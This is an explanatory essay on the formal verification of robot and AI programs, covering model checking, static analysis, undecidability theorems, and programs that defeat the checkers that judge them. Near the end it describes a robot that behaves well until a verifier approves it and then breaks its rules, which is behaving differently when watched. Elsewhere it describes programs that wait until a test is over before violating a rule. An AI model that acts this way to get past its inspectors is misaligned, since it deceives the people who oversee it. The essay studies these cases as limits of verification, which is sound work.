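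The code may also differ from the model. Mitsch and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements the same kind of steering algorithm, but reasoned about the robot's motion only with pen and paper. Mitsch and colleagues' own proof covers the motion but not the C program. An inspector who wants to rule out collisions by a real robot needs both kinds of proof.

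### Checking every state of a program

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so nobody could check the braking controller one case at a time. A rule-based program that chooses between plans may have few enough cases for a computer to check them all, which is the idea behind model checking.

A model checker needs a description of the system, given as a set of states and the steps between them, and a property to check. A state is one combination of values for everything the program keeps track of. The property is usually written in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, records each state it reaches, and stops when no step leads to a new state. If the property fails, the checker can print the steps that led to the failure.

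Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues suggest in *Verification for space robotics* that model checking is popular because it is easy to explain as "exhaustive testing". Its main weakness is the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact in the model. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion combinations. Inspectors often have to leave out detail to make the check feasible, and the proof then does not cover what they left out.

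*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied model checking to robots that may face a choice between bad options. The top level of the controller is a program called a rational agent, which stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is stored information about the world, which may be wrong. The agent chooses a plan, and ordinary control software carries it out. The paper showed that the agent always picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

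Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues had set out the method in 2013 in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They worked through three cases involving unmanned aircraft, after discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If none of these is available or working, the agent asks a planner for others, and the planner labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate.

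An ethical policy gives each concern a rank, and a higher number means a graver violation. The agent compares plans by the gravest concern each would violate, then by how many concerns they would violate at each rank. For example, an aircraft low on fuel can land in a field with power lines (violating concerns at ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1), a field with people in it (5 and 2) or an empty public road (4 and 2). The agent rejects the field with people because landing there violates a concern at rank 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, and the agent chooses the road because landing there violates nothing at rank 3.

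### An aircraft on a collision course

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues model-checked a case in which an unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace. Its sensor detects another aircraft approaching head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent requests a route to the right and follows it. The other aircraft, whose pilot may be malicious or badly trained, stays on a collision course.

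The agent does not reuse a plan that has already failed for the same goal, and all its ordinary plans involve turning right. It therefore turns to the planner, which returns three options:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule that aircraft turn right | 2 |
| Return to base | Avoiding collisions with aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule; avoiding objects on the ground; avoiding collisions with aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

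The agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent has to choose between returning to base and landing. Both risk a collision with an aircraft, but landing also violates two other concerns. The agent returns to base, and this time it gets away.

For the proof, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that any plan might succeed or fail. They checked four properties, one for each concern. Whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried must risk one too. Whenever it believes the plan risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan must risk hitting either those or an aircraft. The other two properties follow the same pattern. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

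These properties rule out an emergency landing while a left turn is still available, because a left turn doesn't risk hitting an aircraft. An agent that preferred the landing to the return to base would still pass all four checks, because both of those plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the best option.

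Even with those properties, the proof would cover only the agent's choice given its beliefs. If the sensor reports an aircraft that is not there, the agent may break the turn-right rule unnecessarily. If the planner does not detect that the route back to base passes over a crowd, the agent will compare the plans without that information. The 2013 prototype used a stand-in for the planner, with options written by hand for each case.

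The proof does not show that the ranking is right either. In another of the paper's cases, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as 4, the gravest outcome, and damaging the unmanned aircraft as 1, the least grave, and the agent turns left. The printed code reverses the ranks. This is probably a slip in the listing, but an agent that used those numbers with the paper's comparison rule would carry straight on. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either version.

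The prototype also assumes that its designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith verified ethical rules for an unmanned aircraft while allowing for changes in its surroundings. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the model-checking approach to a "consequence engine", which estimates the outcome of each possible action before an ethical logic selects one. A proof about the selection then depends on those estimates as well as on the robot's beliefs about the present.

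Someone still has to check the parts that supply the beliefs. Cardoso and colleagues divide a simple planetary rover into a vision system, a planner, an agent that selects a plan, and an interface to the hardware. They give each part a contract that states what the part may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. For example, the agent may assume that every plan it receives includes the rover's destination, and must guarantee that it chooses the shortest plan.

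In their rover example, formal methods suit only the planner and the agent, and ordinary testing is the only option listed for the vision system. They count 9 of the 12 combinations of part and method as possible and call this a confidence of 75 percent. That figure shows how widely someone could check the rover, but it isn't the probability that the rover works. If the vision system overlooks a boulder, the agent may correctly choose the shortest plan and still send the rover into the boulder.

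### Searching the code for a path

Static analysis checks whether any path through the code leads to a forbidden command. An analysis program maps which instructions can follow which, without running the code. If no path leads from the start of the control program to the command that fires the laser, and nothing outside the control program can fire the laser, the inspector can rule out firing. The method works directly on the code, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program.

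Reading the control program is more informative than searching its text for a command, because the search may find the command in an old routine that nothing calls. Reading the program can also establish that a command runs only under some condition, as the blue-minimizing robot's command to fire does.

The map must include every route the robot could take. Some programs select which routine to call while running, for example by looking up an incoming message in a table. To be sound, the analysis must include a route from such a call to every routine it cannot rule out. This adds routes the robot will never take, and some of them may lead to the laser.

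Conditions cause false alarms as well. Suppose a delivery cart must never open its lid while its speed sensor shows that it is moving. On each cycle its program does this:

```
read speed
moving = (speed > 0)
if button pressed and not moving:
    open lid
```

The program is correct. Suppose the analysis keeps a separate range of possible values for each variable. The sensor reads from 0 to 2 m/s, so the range for *speed* is 0 to 2. At the last line, the analysis has established that *moving* is false, but it has no record that *moving* was computed from *speed*. It therefore leaves the range for *speed* at 0 to 2 and warns that the lid may open at 2 m/s.

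A more precise analysis could treat *speed* at zero and *speed* above zero as separate cases. The lid can open only in the first case, so the warning disappears. But 20 independent yes-or-no conditions would produce more than a million cases, so practical tools merge many of them, which leaves some false alarms. More computing power would reduce the number of false alarms, but the impossibility theorems show that no algorithm can settle every case for every program.

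For each false alarm, the inspector has to check whether the reported path can really occur. If there are hundreds, someone may dismiss a real problem by mistake. A tool can avoid this by reporting only paths it rates as likely, but then it is no longer sound, and a report with no warnings doesn't rule anything out.

### What researchers have verified

A 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and others covered papers from 2007 to 2018 on formal methods for autonomous robots. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues extended the period to 2024 in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). They also searched more widely, and narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers. The figures below for the 2019 survey are the ones Cardoso and colleagues reproduce.

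| Method | 2019 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Monitoring while the robot runs | 3 | 24 |
| Combinations of formal methods | 8 | 31 |

The categories in the 2025 survey overlap, so a paper may count more than once. The survey also found 17 papers that generate plans from a specification and 15 that generate controllers, instead of checking ones that people wrote. Another six used only formal specification. The large increases since 2019 do not measure growth in the field, because the two surveys used different searches. Within the 2025 survey, however, the number of papers a year has generally risen, and monitoring has become much more common since 2013.

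The survey by Azaiez and colleagues included only robots that can move around their environment, whether on the ground, in water, in the air or in space. This excludes a factory arm bolted to a bench. Their search terms included cars, ships, planes and drones, and one of the papers they cite model-checks an autonomous wheel loader. They don't give totals for each type of robot, so we can't tell from the survey whether drones have had more attention than cars.

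The figures for properties count the notations researchers used, not the behaviours they wanted to exclude. Ninety papers wrote properties in temporal logic, and 21 used probabilistic versions, which can express a requirement such as "the robot reaches its charger with a probability of at least 99%". Only four used dynamic logic, which includes the notation in the braking proofs. To describe the robot itself, 117 papers used states and transitions, and 12 used differential equations. Most of this research therefore describes a robot as moving between separate states, which is closer to the aircraft example than to the braking one.

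The survey has no category for static analysis. Azaiez and colleagues searched by name for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification, and they warn that this may have inflated the totals for those methods compared with others. The missing category therefore isn't evidence that robot developers don't use static analysis.

Thirty-one of the papers apply formal methods to a robot with at least one component based on machine learning or a similar technique. Such papers have become more common since 2018, but there were still at most six a year. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) judged that full formal verification was probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of such components and partly because of the size of the task.

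Published proofs also reveal little about the robots people buy. Cardoso and colleagues report that the most obvious limitation the 2019 survey found was that robot software developers rarely adopt formal methods. Developers often see these methods as difficult and as an extra step in an already complicated process, and they often lack the right tools. A developer who verifies a design still has to make sure the finished code matches it.

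## Why no procedure can judge every robot program

No procedure can take any robot program and any specification and always determine correctly whether the robot meets the specification. Better tools and more motivated developers would let inspectors verify more robots, but they would not remove this limit. The explanation starts with a result about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem

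Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever, often because of a loop whose exit condition is never met. The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will stop. Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short proof. Suppose someone had an algorithm *H* that took any program and any input and always gave the right answer. They could use it to write another program, *D*, whose input is the text of a program *B*:

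```
D(B):
    if H(B, B) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Here *H*(*B*, *B*) is the answer to whether *B* halts when its input is its own text. If *D* halts when run on its own text, then *H* returns "halts", which sends *D* into an endless loop. If *D* does not halt, then *H* returns "does not halt", which makes *D* stop. Both cases are contradictory, so *H* cannot exist.

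Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But a program that is still running after a year might stop at the next step or never, so waiting cannot confirm that it runs for ever.

Many programs are also easy to judge. A program with no loops halts, and a program that only repeats an empty loop forever does not. Englert and colleagues point out that people can devise many such tests to show that a program halts or that it doesn't, but any set of tests that an algorithm can apply will miss or misjudge some programs.

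### Rice's theorem

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result from halting to nearly everything programs do. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) summarises his theorem: every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. "Never outputs a negative number" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of the text, which anyone can check by counting.

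The proof turns questions about halting into questions about the property. It uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that simulates it without outputting anything and, if the simulation finishes, outputs −1. This program outputs a negative number exactly if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which programs never output negative numbers could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For other properties, the program does something else after the simulation.

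### Why robots needed a separate proof

Rice's proof doesn't carry over directly to robots. His theorem is about programs that take an input, compute and may stop with an answer. A robot's program repeats its cycle forever, taking in new signals each time, and has to respond within a bounded time. No robot in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model ever halts, so the question of whether a program halts has the same answer for all of them.

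The trick in the proof also fails. Suppose someone changed the blue-minimizing robot's program so that, within a single cycle, it simulated a Turing machine to the end and then fired at whatever was in view. If the machine never halted, the cycle would never end, so the program would not be a valid robot program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robot detects a cycle that exceeds its limit, outputs *nil* and goes on to the next one. The robot would then do nothing whether the machine ran for ever or halted after the limit, so its behaviour would not show which.

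The time limit lets an inspector work out any single response, since each takes only a limited number of instructions. But it doesn't make robots easier to judge than other programs, because an exclusion covers all of the robot's cycles, and a computation too long for one cycle can be spread over many.

### Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem

The theorem that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen proved in 2022 applies to properties that are non-trivial and regular. A property *P* is non-trivial if at least one robot satisfies it and at least one does not. It is regular if it meets two conditions:

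- If a stream of behaviour breaks *P*, it still breaks *P* after any finite period of idling is put in front of it.
- If a stream that consists only of idling breaks *P*, it still breaks *P* after any finite period of activity is put in front of it.

The rule "the laser never fires at an image without blue" is regular. A forbidden shot breaks it even if the robot waited first, and idling never breaks it, so the second condition does not apply. The rule "the robot returns to its charger again and again for ever" is also regular, because a robot that idles for ever breaks it no matter how often it charged before.

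Some deadlines are not regular, such as the rule "no shots in the first ten cycles". A robot that fires in its first cycle breaks this rule, but it would comply if it idled for ten cycles first. An inspector can determine whether any given robot obeys the rule by checking every sequence of ten situations, because there are finitely many signals and so finitely many such sequences.

The theorem is that if *P* is regular, an algorithm can tell which robots satisfy *P* only if *P* is trivial. The converse is obvious, because if *P* is trivial, the algorithm can give the same answer every time. To prove the theorem, we number the Turing machines and let machine *e* be any one of them. No algorithm can tell, for every *e*, whether machine *e* halts on input *e*.

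Suppose first that an idle robot satisfies *P*, as it does with the rule about the laser. Since *P* is non-trivial, some robot *N* breaks it, perhaps by firing at everything. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen combine the two into a robot whose program amounts to this:

```
repeat forever:
    read the sensors
    if machine e has not halted yet:
        simulate its next few steps
        do nothing
    else:
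        behave like N
```

If machine *e* never halts, this robot idles for ever and satisfies *P*. If *e* halts, the robot starts to behave like *N* and will break *P* in some sequence of situations, assuming it can still meet those situations after the wait. The idling makes no difference, because *P* is regular. The robot therefore satisfies *P* exactly if *e* never halts. Anyone can write this program mechanically for any *e*, so an algorithm that could judge every robot would also solve the halting problem.

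If idling breaks *P*, as it does with the rule about the charger, the combined robot instead behaves like one that satisfies *P* while it simulates machine *e*. If the machine halts, the robot idles from then on and breaks *P*. So the robot again satisfies *P* if and only if machine *e* never halts.

The simulated machine need not involve lasers or chargers, and each cycle takes only a moment. Someone watching the first robot would see it standing still and could not tell whether it would start shooting in an hour, in a century or never.

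Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that the proof extends to a stronger result. Even a method that may run forever on robots it cannot approve, instead of rejecting them, cannot approve every robot that satisfies *P* without also approving some that do not.

Simulating a Turing machine may require unlimited memory, so the theorem assumes either that the robot's own processor has unlimited memory or that the robot can run the simulation on an outside computer "in the cloud" and wait to learn whether the machine has halted.

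Their 2021 report contains an earlier version of the theorem. The proof starts with a robot whose program always satisfies *P* but would stop doing so if someone replaced certain sections that carry out its actions. A modified robot runs the original program while simulating a Turing machine, 100 steps per cycle, and switches to the replacement sections if the machine halts. The modified robot always satisfies *P* if and only if the machine never halts, so again no algorithm can decide for every robot program whether it always satisfies *P*.

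The main difference is in what counts as non-trivial. In the 2021 report, a single program must have both a good and a bad version. In the 2022 report, any good robot and any bad robot are enough, provided the property is regular. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede in the 2021 report that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice. Both reports also prove a second theorem, about robots that can use an inspector's verdict on themselves.

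### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert and colleagues wanted a case in which a robot has all the relevant information and one of its two choices is clearly right, yet no algorithm can always find the right one. They imagine a former saboteur who says she has reformed. She has written the control software for a railway switch and delivers it in person, along with the source code.

A robot guard has detained a woman who wants to install train-control software. The guard must work out whether any input would make the software send a train onto a closed track where people are working. If none would, the guard must eventually release her and let her install it. If the software is malicious, she must stay in custody. In the final version of the case, she also promises that the software runs in linear time, meaning that it finishes within *c* × *n* + *c* steps on any input of *n* bits,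 for some fixed number *c*. Her promise rules out endless loops, so the halting problem might seem not to apply.

Their Proposition 10 states that, even for programs that keep such a promise, no algorithm can always tell whether some input makes the program execute a given instruction. To prove this, take any program *B* and any input *y*, and write switch software that, on an input of *n* bits, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*. If *B* has halted by then, the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone.

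This software works as the engineer promised, because it simulates only as many steps of *B* as its input has bits. If *B* halts after 5,000 steps, every input of at least 5,000 bits sends a train towards the workers, and shorter inputs are harmless. If *B* never halts, every input is harmless. The guard can check any one input quickly, but would have to solve the halting problem to know whether every input is harmless.

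Proposition 10 also applies to static analysis. Searching a program for a path to a forbidden command is the same problem, so a tool that always reaches a verdict must raise some false alarms or miss some real paths.

Real programs have contained dormant instructions. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, whose effects appeared only on a particular date, and surveillance software for German authorities, which contained code that would have violated the constitution if activated.

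The guard's predicament is more artificial, because it depends on a rule that makes the engineer's freedom depend on a correct verdict on her software. If the guard could release her without installing the software, the guard would never endanger the workers or imprison an innocent person. The railway would sometimes reject good software, but that is a much smaller loss.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

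The theorems so far concern methods that must give the right answer for every robot. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) separates confirming that a program breaks a rule from confirming that it keeps one, two tasks that such a method combines. In the paper's setting, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run.

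A procedure confirms a group of programs if it eventually says yes to every program in the group and never says yes to one outside it. It may run for ever on programs outside the group. For three kinds of rule, Pérez-Acle proves the following:

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm all violations? | Can a procedure confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
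| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program opens the safe by running the program until it does. If a robot's program depends on what its sensors detect, an inspector has to try one sequence of situations after another, but any violation still turns up after a finite time. Compliance is harder to confirm because some programs simulate a Turing machine and open the safe only if that machine halts. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

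The report and the requests are even harder to judge. Two reports that have matched so far may differ later, and if one stops before the other, the gatekeeper cannot tell whether it has ended or is slow. For the requests, a program could respond to request number *n* by simulating a Turing machine for *n* steps, then answering if the machine is still running and looping forever if it has halted. This program answers every request if and only if the machine never halts, so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. Another program could simulate the machine to the end before answering anything. It would leave requests unanswered if and only if the machine never halts, so no procedure can confirm every violation either.

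Pérez-Acle shows the general principle behind the table, which is that a procedure can confirm that a program belongs to a group only if a finite record of the program's visible behaviour is enough to prove it, whatever the program does afterwards. "The robot sounds its horn in its first cycle" meets this condition, because nothing the robot does later can change what it did in that cycle. "The robot never fires at an image without blue" does not, because the robot may still fire at such an image in the next cycle.

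One of the preprint's programs shows how hard it can be to confirm compliance even when the code is short and clear:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, …:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program will open the safe if and only if the conjecture is false. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, it ran for a million steps and checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe. A similar program, written to open the safe if it found a square of at least one million, opened it at step 1,001.

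A robot could run the Goldbach search a few steps per cycle and fire its laser if it found a counterexample. An inspector could understand every line of its program and still not yet be able to say whether it will ever fire. A proof of the conjecture would settle the question for this robot, but not for robots that simulate other machines.

### Checking under a time limit

Rules with a time limit avoid the halting problem. To find out whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it for *T* steps in a sandbox, an environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. The gatekeeper might hope to get the answer faster by reading the code.

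Pérez-Acle shows that no method can be both always right and much faster. For any checking method, someone can write a program that runs the method on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so the verdict is wrong whenever the program has time to act on it. A method that is always right must therefore take so long that the program has no time left to act, which on an ordinary computer means a number of steps roughly proportional to *T*.

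The program that forces this delay is short. Each doubling of the limit adds about one bit to its length but doubles the minimum work the checker must do. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checking methods, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven misjudged the programs built against them at every limit. One ran the program for half the limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

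For a robot, even running the program for the whole limit is not enough. The preprint's rule about the safe concerns a program with one fixed input, so the gatekeeper only has to run it once. A robot that completes 100 cycles a second completes 3.6 million in a ten-hour shift. If its only sensor is an on-off switch, it could receive any of 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of readings during that shift. Nobody could run them all, so an inspector needs an argument that covers many sequences at once, such as an invariant.

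### How often hard cases turn up

The theorems establish that hard cases exist, but not how common they are. To get an idea, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, with 200,000 of each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning that they performed the forbidden action at some point.

A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden happened. An 8-step test wrongly approved none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, the error rate fell to 2.9% with a 16-step test and 0.2% with a 32-step test. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs had performed the forbidden action by step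 6.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical". Random programs rarely delay a violation for long, but someone who wants to fool the test can write a program that waits until the test is over.

The figures probably understate how common the problem is, because Pérez-Acle left programs out of the error counts if the available methods could not determine whether they were safe. A program that waits a very long time before doing something forbidden is likely to have been left out.

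Random programs are also a poor guide to how robots behave. A robot may run a calibration routine once a year or change its behaviour after 5,000 hours of use, so its first violation could come billions of steps after it is switched on. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the simulations do not estimate how deployed systems behave and that sampling programs differently would give different rates.

Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. When the rule required a program to publish the same report for either secret, the test still rejected a few programs that complied. From 64 steps upwards, this share stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on the programs' length. These programs published the same endless report at a different speed for each secret, so whenever the test stopped, one copy was longer than the other.

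No experiment could establish what share of all programs is hard to judge, because there are infinitely many programs. Englert and colleagues note that the share depends heavily on how people encode programs as strings of symbols. Inspectors are better off asking who wrote the program and why. A manufacturer who wants approval has good reason to avoid code that nobody can judge, but the railway engineer has good reason to write it if she has not reformed.

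### Finite memory

Real robots have finite memory, so the theorems that rely on unlimited memory do not strictly apply to them. A robot with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* states. Therefore, a model checker can in principle visit every state the robot can reach and determine whether it ever fires at an image without blue.

Checking every state doesn't work as a general method because there are too many states, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. A memory of 1,024 bytes, enough for about 170 words of plain text, holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would get through about 3 × 10³⁴ of them in a billion years.

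A cleverer method cannot always avoid this work. Pérez-Acle applies the result about time limits to programs with *m* bits of memory and shows that any method that judges them all correctly needs a number of steps proportional to 2*ᵐ* for some of them. Such a method also needs at least about *m* bits of memory.

These are worst cases, and inspectors often do far better. The model checker that verified the choices of an unmanned aircraft on a collision course had to visit only 54 states. The braking proof for wheeled robots covers infinitely many distances and speeds with one inequality. Most of a robot's memory may hold maps, images and logs that don't affect the behavior an inspector wants to rule out. If the inspector can show that only two stored values affect whether the laser fires, they can ignore the rest of the memory when answering that question.

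A connection to an outside computer complicates this, because the robot's behaviour may then depend on far more memory than it carries. The inspector can treat outside messages as another input and assume that any message might arrive at any time. If, whatever messages it receives, the robot cannot fire at an image without blue, the inspector can ignore the outside computer. If a message could trigger such a shot, the inspector has to examine the outside computer too or reject the robot.

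### Judging one robot at a time

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every robot program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, the condition in front of the blue-minimizing robot's command to fire shows that the robot never fires at an image without blue. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's conclusion that inspecting and testing robot programs offers no advantage for deciding non-trivial properties is therefore too strong if it refers to particular robots.

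Inspectors can judge even some of the robots that appear in the theorem's own proof. If machine *e* switches back and forth between two states, anyone who notices this can prove that it never halts and that the robot will therefore idle for ever. The proof requires only some of the machines to be hard to judge.

A sound method also remains possible if it may reject robots it cannot decide about. Any such method fails to approve infinitely many robots that satisfy the specification. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them to the method would make it approve every good robot and no bad ones, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's stronger result rules out. But different methods can miss different robots, so an inspector has reason to try a second method when the first doesn't approve a robot.

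The number of safe programs that a sound method rejects depends on how crude the method is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible system of a simple kind with three, four or five states, and approved only those in which the forbidden action appeared nowhere. This rule never approved an unsafe system. It approved 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

More careful methods did much better on very short programs. Tested on all 483,641 programs with one to four instructions, they reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% and were never wrong. Few programs that short are hard to judge, so this result is little evidence of how well the methods would work on a robot with thousands of lines of code.

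Sound methods of this kind already appear in widely used software. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

Someone who knows why a program is safe can also make it much easier to inspect. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require the makers of intelligent machines to submit a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof may take years or be impossible, but checking one means going through a finite list of steps. The railway engineer would have to supply a proof that her software never sends a train onto the closed track, and the guard would only have to check it.

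An honest engineer might still fail to prove that her software is safe, even when it is. She could then rewrite it more simply, which is usually possible because few switches need to simulate an arbitrary program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann likewise suggest limiting which programs robots may run.

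## Robots that can use the prediction made about them

Pérez-Acle built programs that ran a checking method on their own code and then did the opposite of its verdict. A robot can do the same without running any method if someone tells it the result. Suppose a robot follows this rule:

```
at each junction:
    if someone has announced "left":
        turn right
    else:
        turn left
```

The robot turns right if someone announces that it will turn left, and left if they announce that it will turn right. No announced prediction of its next turn is ever correct, but someone who has read the program can predict the turn correctly every time if they keep the prediction hidden. They can write "right" on a hidden card if another person has announced "left", and write "left" otherwise.

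*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses the problem as an equation. Let *P* be the announced turn and *A* the actual one. The announcement is correct if *P* = *A*, but the program makes *A* = not-*P*, so a correct announcement would have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible. More generally, if a rule *f* determines a robot's action from the announcement, a correct announcement has to satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*).

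### Self-fulfilling predictions

For some robots that equation has a solution. One example is a robot that sets its speed to 0.9 m/s minus half the announced speed. If someone announces 0.8 m/s, it drives at 0.5 m/s, and if they announce 0.4 m/s, it drives at 0.7 m/s. But if they announce 0.6 m/s, it drives at 0.6 m/s, because 0.6 solves *x* = 0.9 − *x*/2. If the robot drives at 0.9 m/s when nobody announces anything, the prediction of 0.6 m/s is self-fulfilling, since it comes true only because someone announced it.

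At least one announcement is correct for this robot because its actual speed changes gradually with the announced speed. It drives faster than announced when the announcement is 0 and slower when it is 1 m/s, so the two speeds must be equal somewhere in between. If a robot's response jumps suddenly, there may be no correct announcement. For example, every announcement is wrong for a robot that drives at 0.4 m/s when the announced speed is at least 0.5 m/s and at 0.7 m/s when it is lower.

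The economist Herbert Simon showed that pollsters can sometimes publish a correct forecast of an election even though the forecast changes how people vote. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that voters' response to the forecast may jump at 50 percent, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, but 4 percent of the electorate will switch from her to her opponent if a poll says she will win. Any forecast above 50 percent gives her 48 percent of the vote, and any other forecast gives her 52 percent, so no published figure can be correct. If only 1 percent would switch, a forecast of 51 percent would come true.

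### A module that judges every interaction

Theorem 2 of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's 2021 report uses a contrary robot to show that a certain kind of judge cannot exist. In their model, robots can read each other's programs and current states and send messages meant to influence one another. A rule about messages is non-trivial if, in at least one situation, one possible message obeys it and another breaks it, whichever robots are involved. For example, when a robot faces a choice between two tracks, an observer may consider it ethical to tell the robot "go left" but unethical to tell it "go right".

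The observer wants a module that can tell, for any two robots, whether the message the first is about to send obeys the rule. The module must always answer yes or no, and the time and memory it uses must stay within limits set by the size of its inputs. Now suppose someone writes this program for a robot:

```
when about to message robot B in this situation:
    if B's program is no longer than this one:
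        ask the module whether a robot with B's program
            would obey the rule when messaging its own copy
        if the answer is yes: send "go right"
        if the answer is no:  send "go left"
```

When the robot meets a copy of itself, it queries the module about the message it is about to send. If the module returns yes, the robot sends the message that breaks the rule. If the module returns no, the robot sends the one that obeys it. The module is wrong either way, so no module can be right about every pair of robots.

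Unlike the proof of Theorem 1, this proof does not need unlimited memory. The robot stores another program no longer than its own and sends the module one query, which the module answers within a fixed limit. The proof also doesn't use the halting problem, because nobody has to find out whether a computation ends. The contradiction comes from the answer itself, however the module reached it. Theorem 2 therefore also covers modules that are not algorithms, such as a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, as long as they always give the same answer to the same query.

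The proof does assume that, in the situations it uses, the message may depend on the receiving robot's program, state and surroundings, but not on the sender's own state. It also assumes that the programming language allows a robot to consult the module. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that nothing prevents a robot from doing so, but an observer could run the module on a separate machine with no connection to the robots. A robot could not then consult that machine, though someone who knew how the module worked could still put a copy of it in the robot.

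Rejecting a good message also does less harm than approving a bad one. If the module answers no, the contrary robot sends the acceptable message. An observer could therefore use a module that answers no whenever the sender has any way to access the module or a copy of it. This module would reject some good messages, but it would never approve a bad one from the contrary robot. The theorem rules out a module that is always right, and the report's claim that ethical governors are impossible also rests on this result. The theorem does not rule out a sound module, meaning one that never approves a bad message.

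### Testing a robot that knows the verdict

Theorem 2 of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's 2022 report shows that, for any regular, non-trivial property, no verifier of any kind is right about every robot, even if it tests the robot as well as reading its program. The verifier puts the robot through situations of its choice for a finite time, then stops and gives a verdict. The theorem assumes that the robot can follow the verifier's progress and learn the verdict.

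A robot can satisfy the specification until the verifier stops and approves it, and only then start to violate it, so approving this robot is a mistake. To show that rejecting it is also a mistake, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the verifier gives the same verdict in every session, whichever situations it chooses. A robot that is rejected in every session never receives the approval that would trigger the violation, so it always satisfies the specification.

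They call this requirement "quite strong". A verifier that was always right would meet it, because a robot either satisfies the property or it doesn't. Ordinary testers may not meet it, because a situation that triggers a violation can come up in one session and not in another. The theorem shows that no tester can be infallible, but not how often such testers are wrong.

Keeping the verdict secret may not help for long. If people only put approved robots to work, a robot could infer that it had passed because it was now in a warehouse instead of a laboratory. An inspector who suspects this should look for any part of the program that runs only after approval.

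### Predicting a person who wants to prove you wrong

Philosophers were debating this problem decades before the two reports. Scriven called a person contrapredictive if they care more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option they end up with. Psychologists had long known that people may defy a prediction they hear. A psychologist can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, but Scriven argued that sometimes no correct prediction exists.

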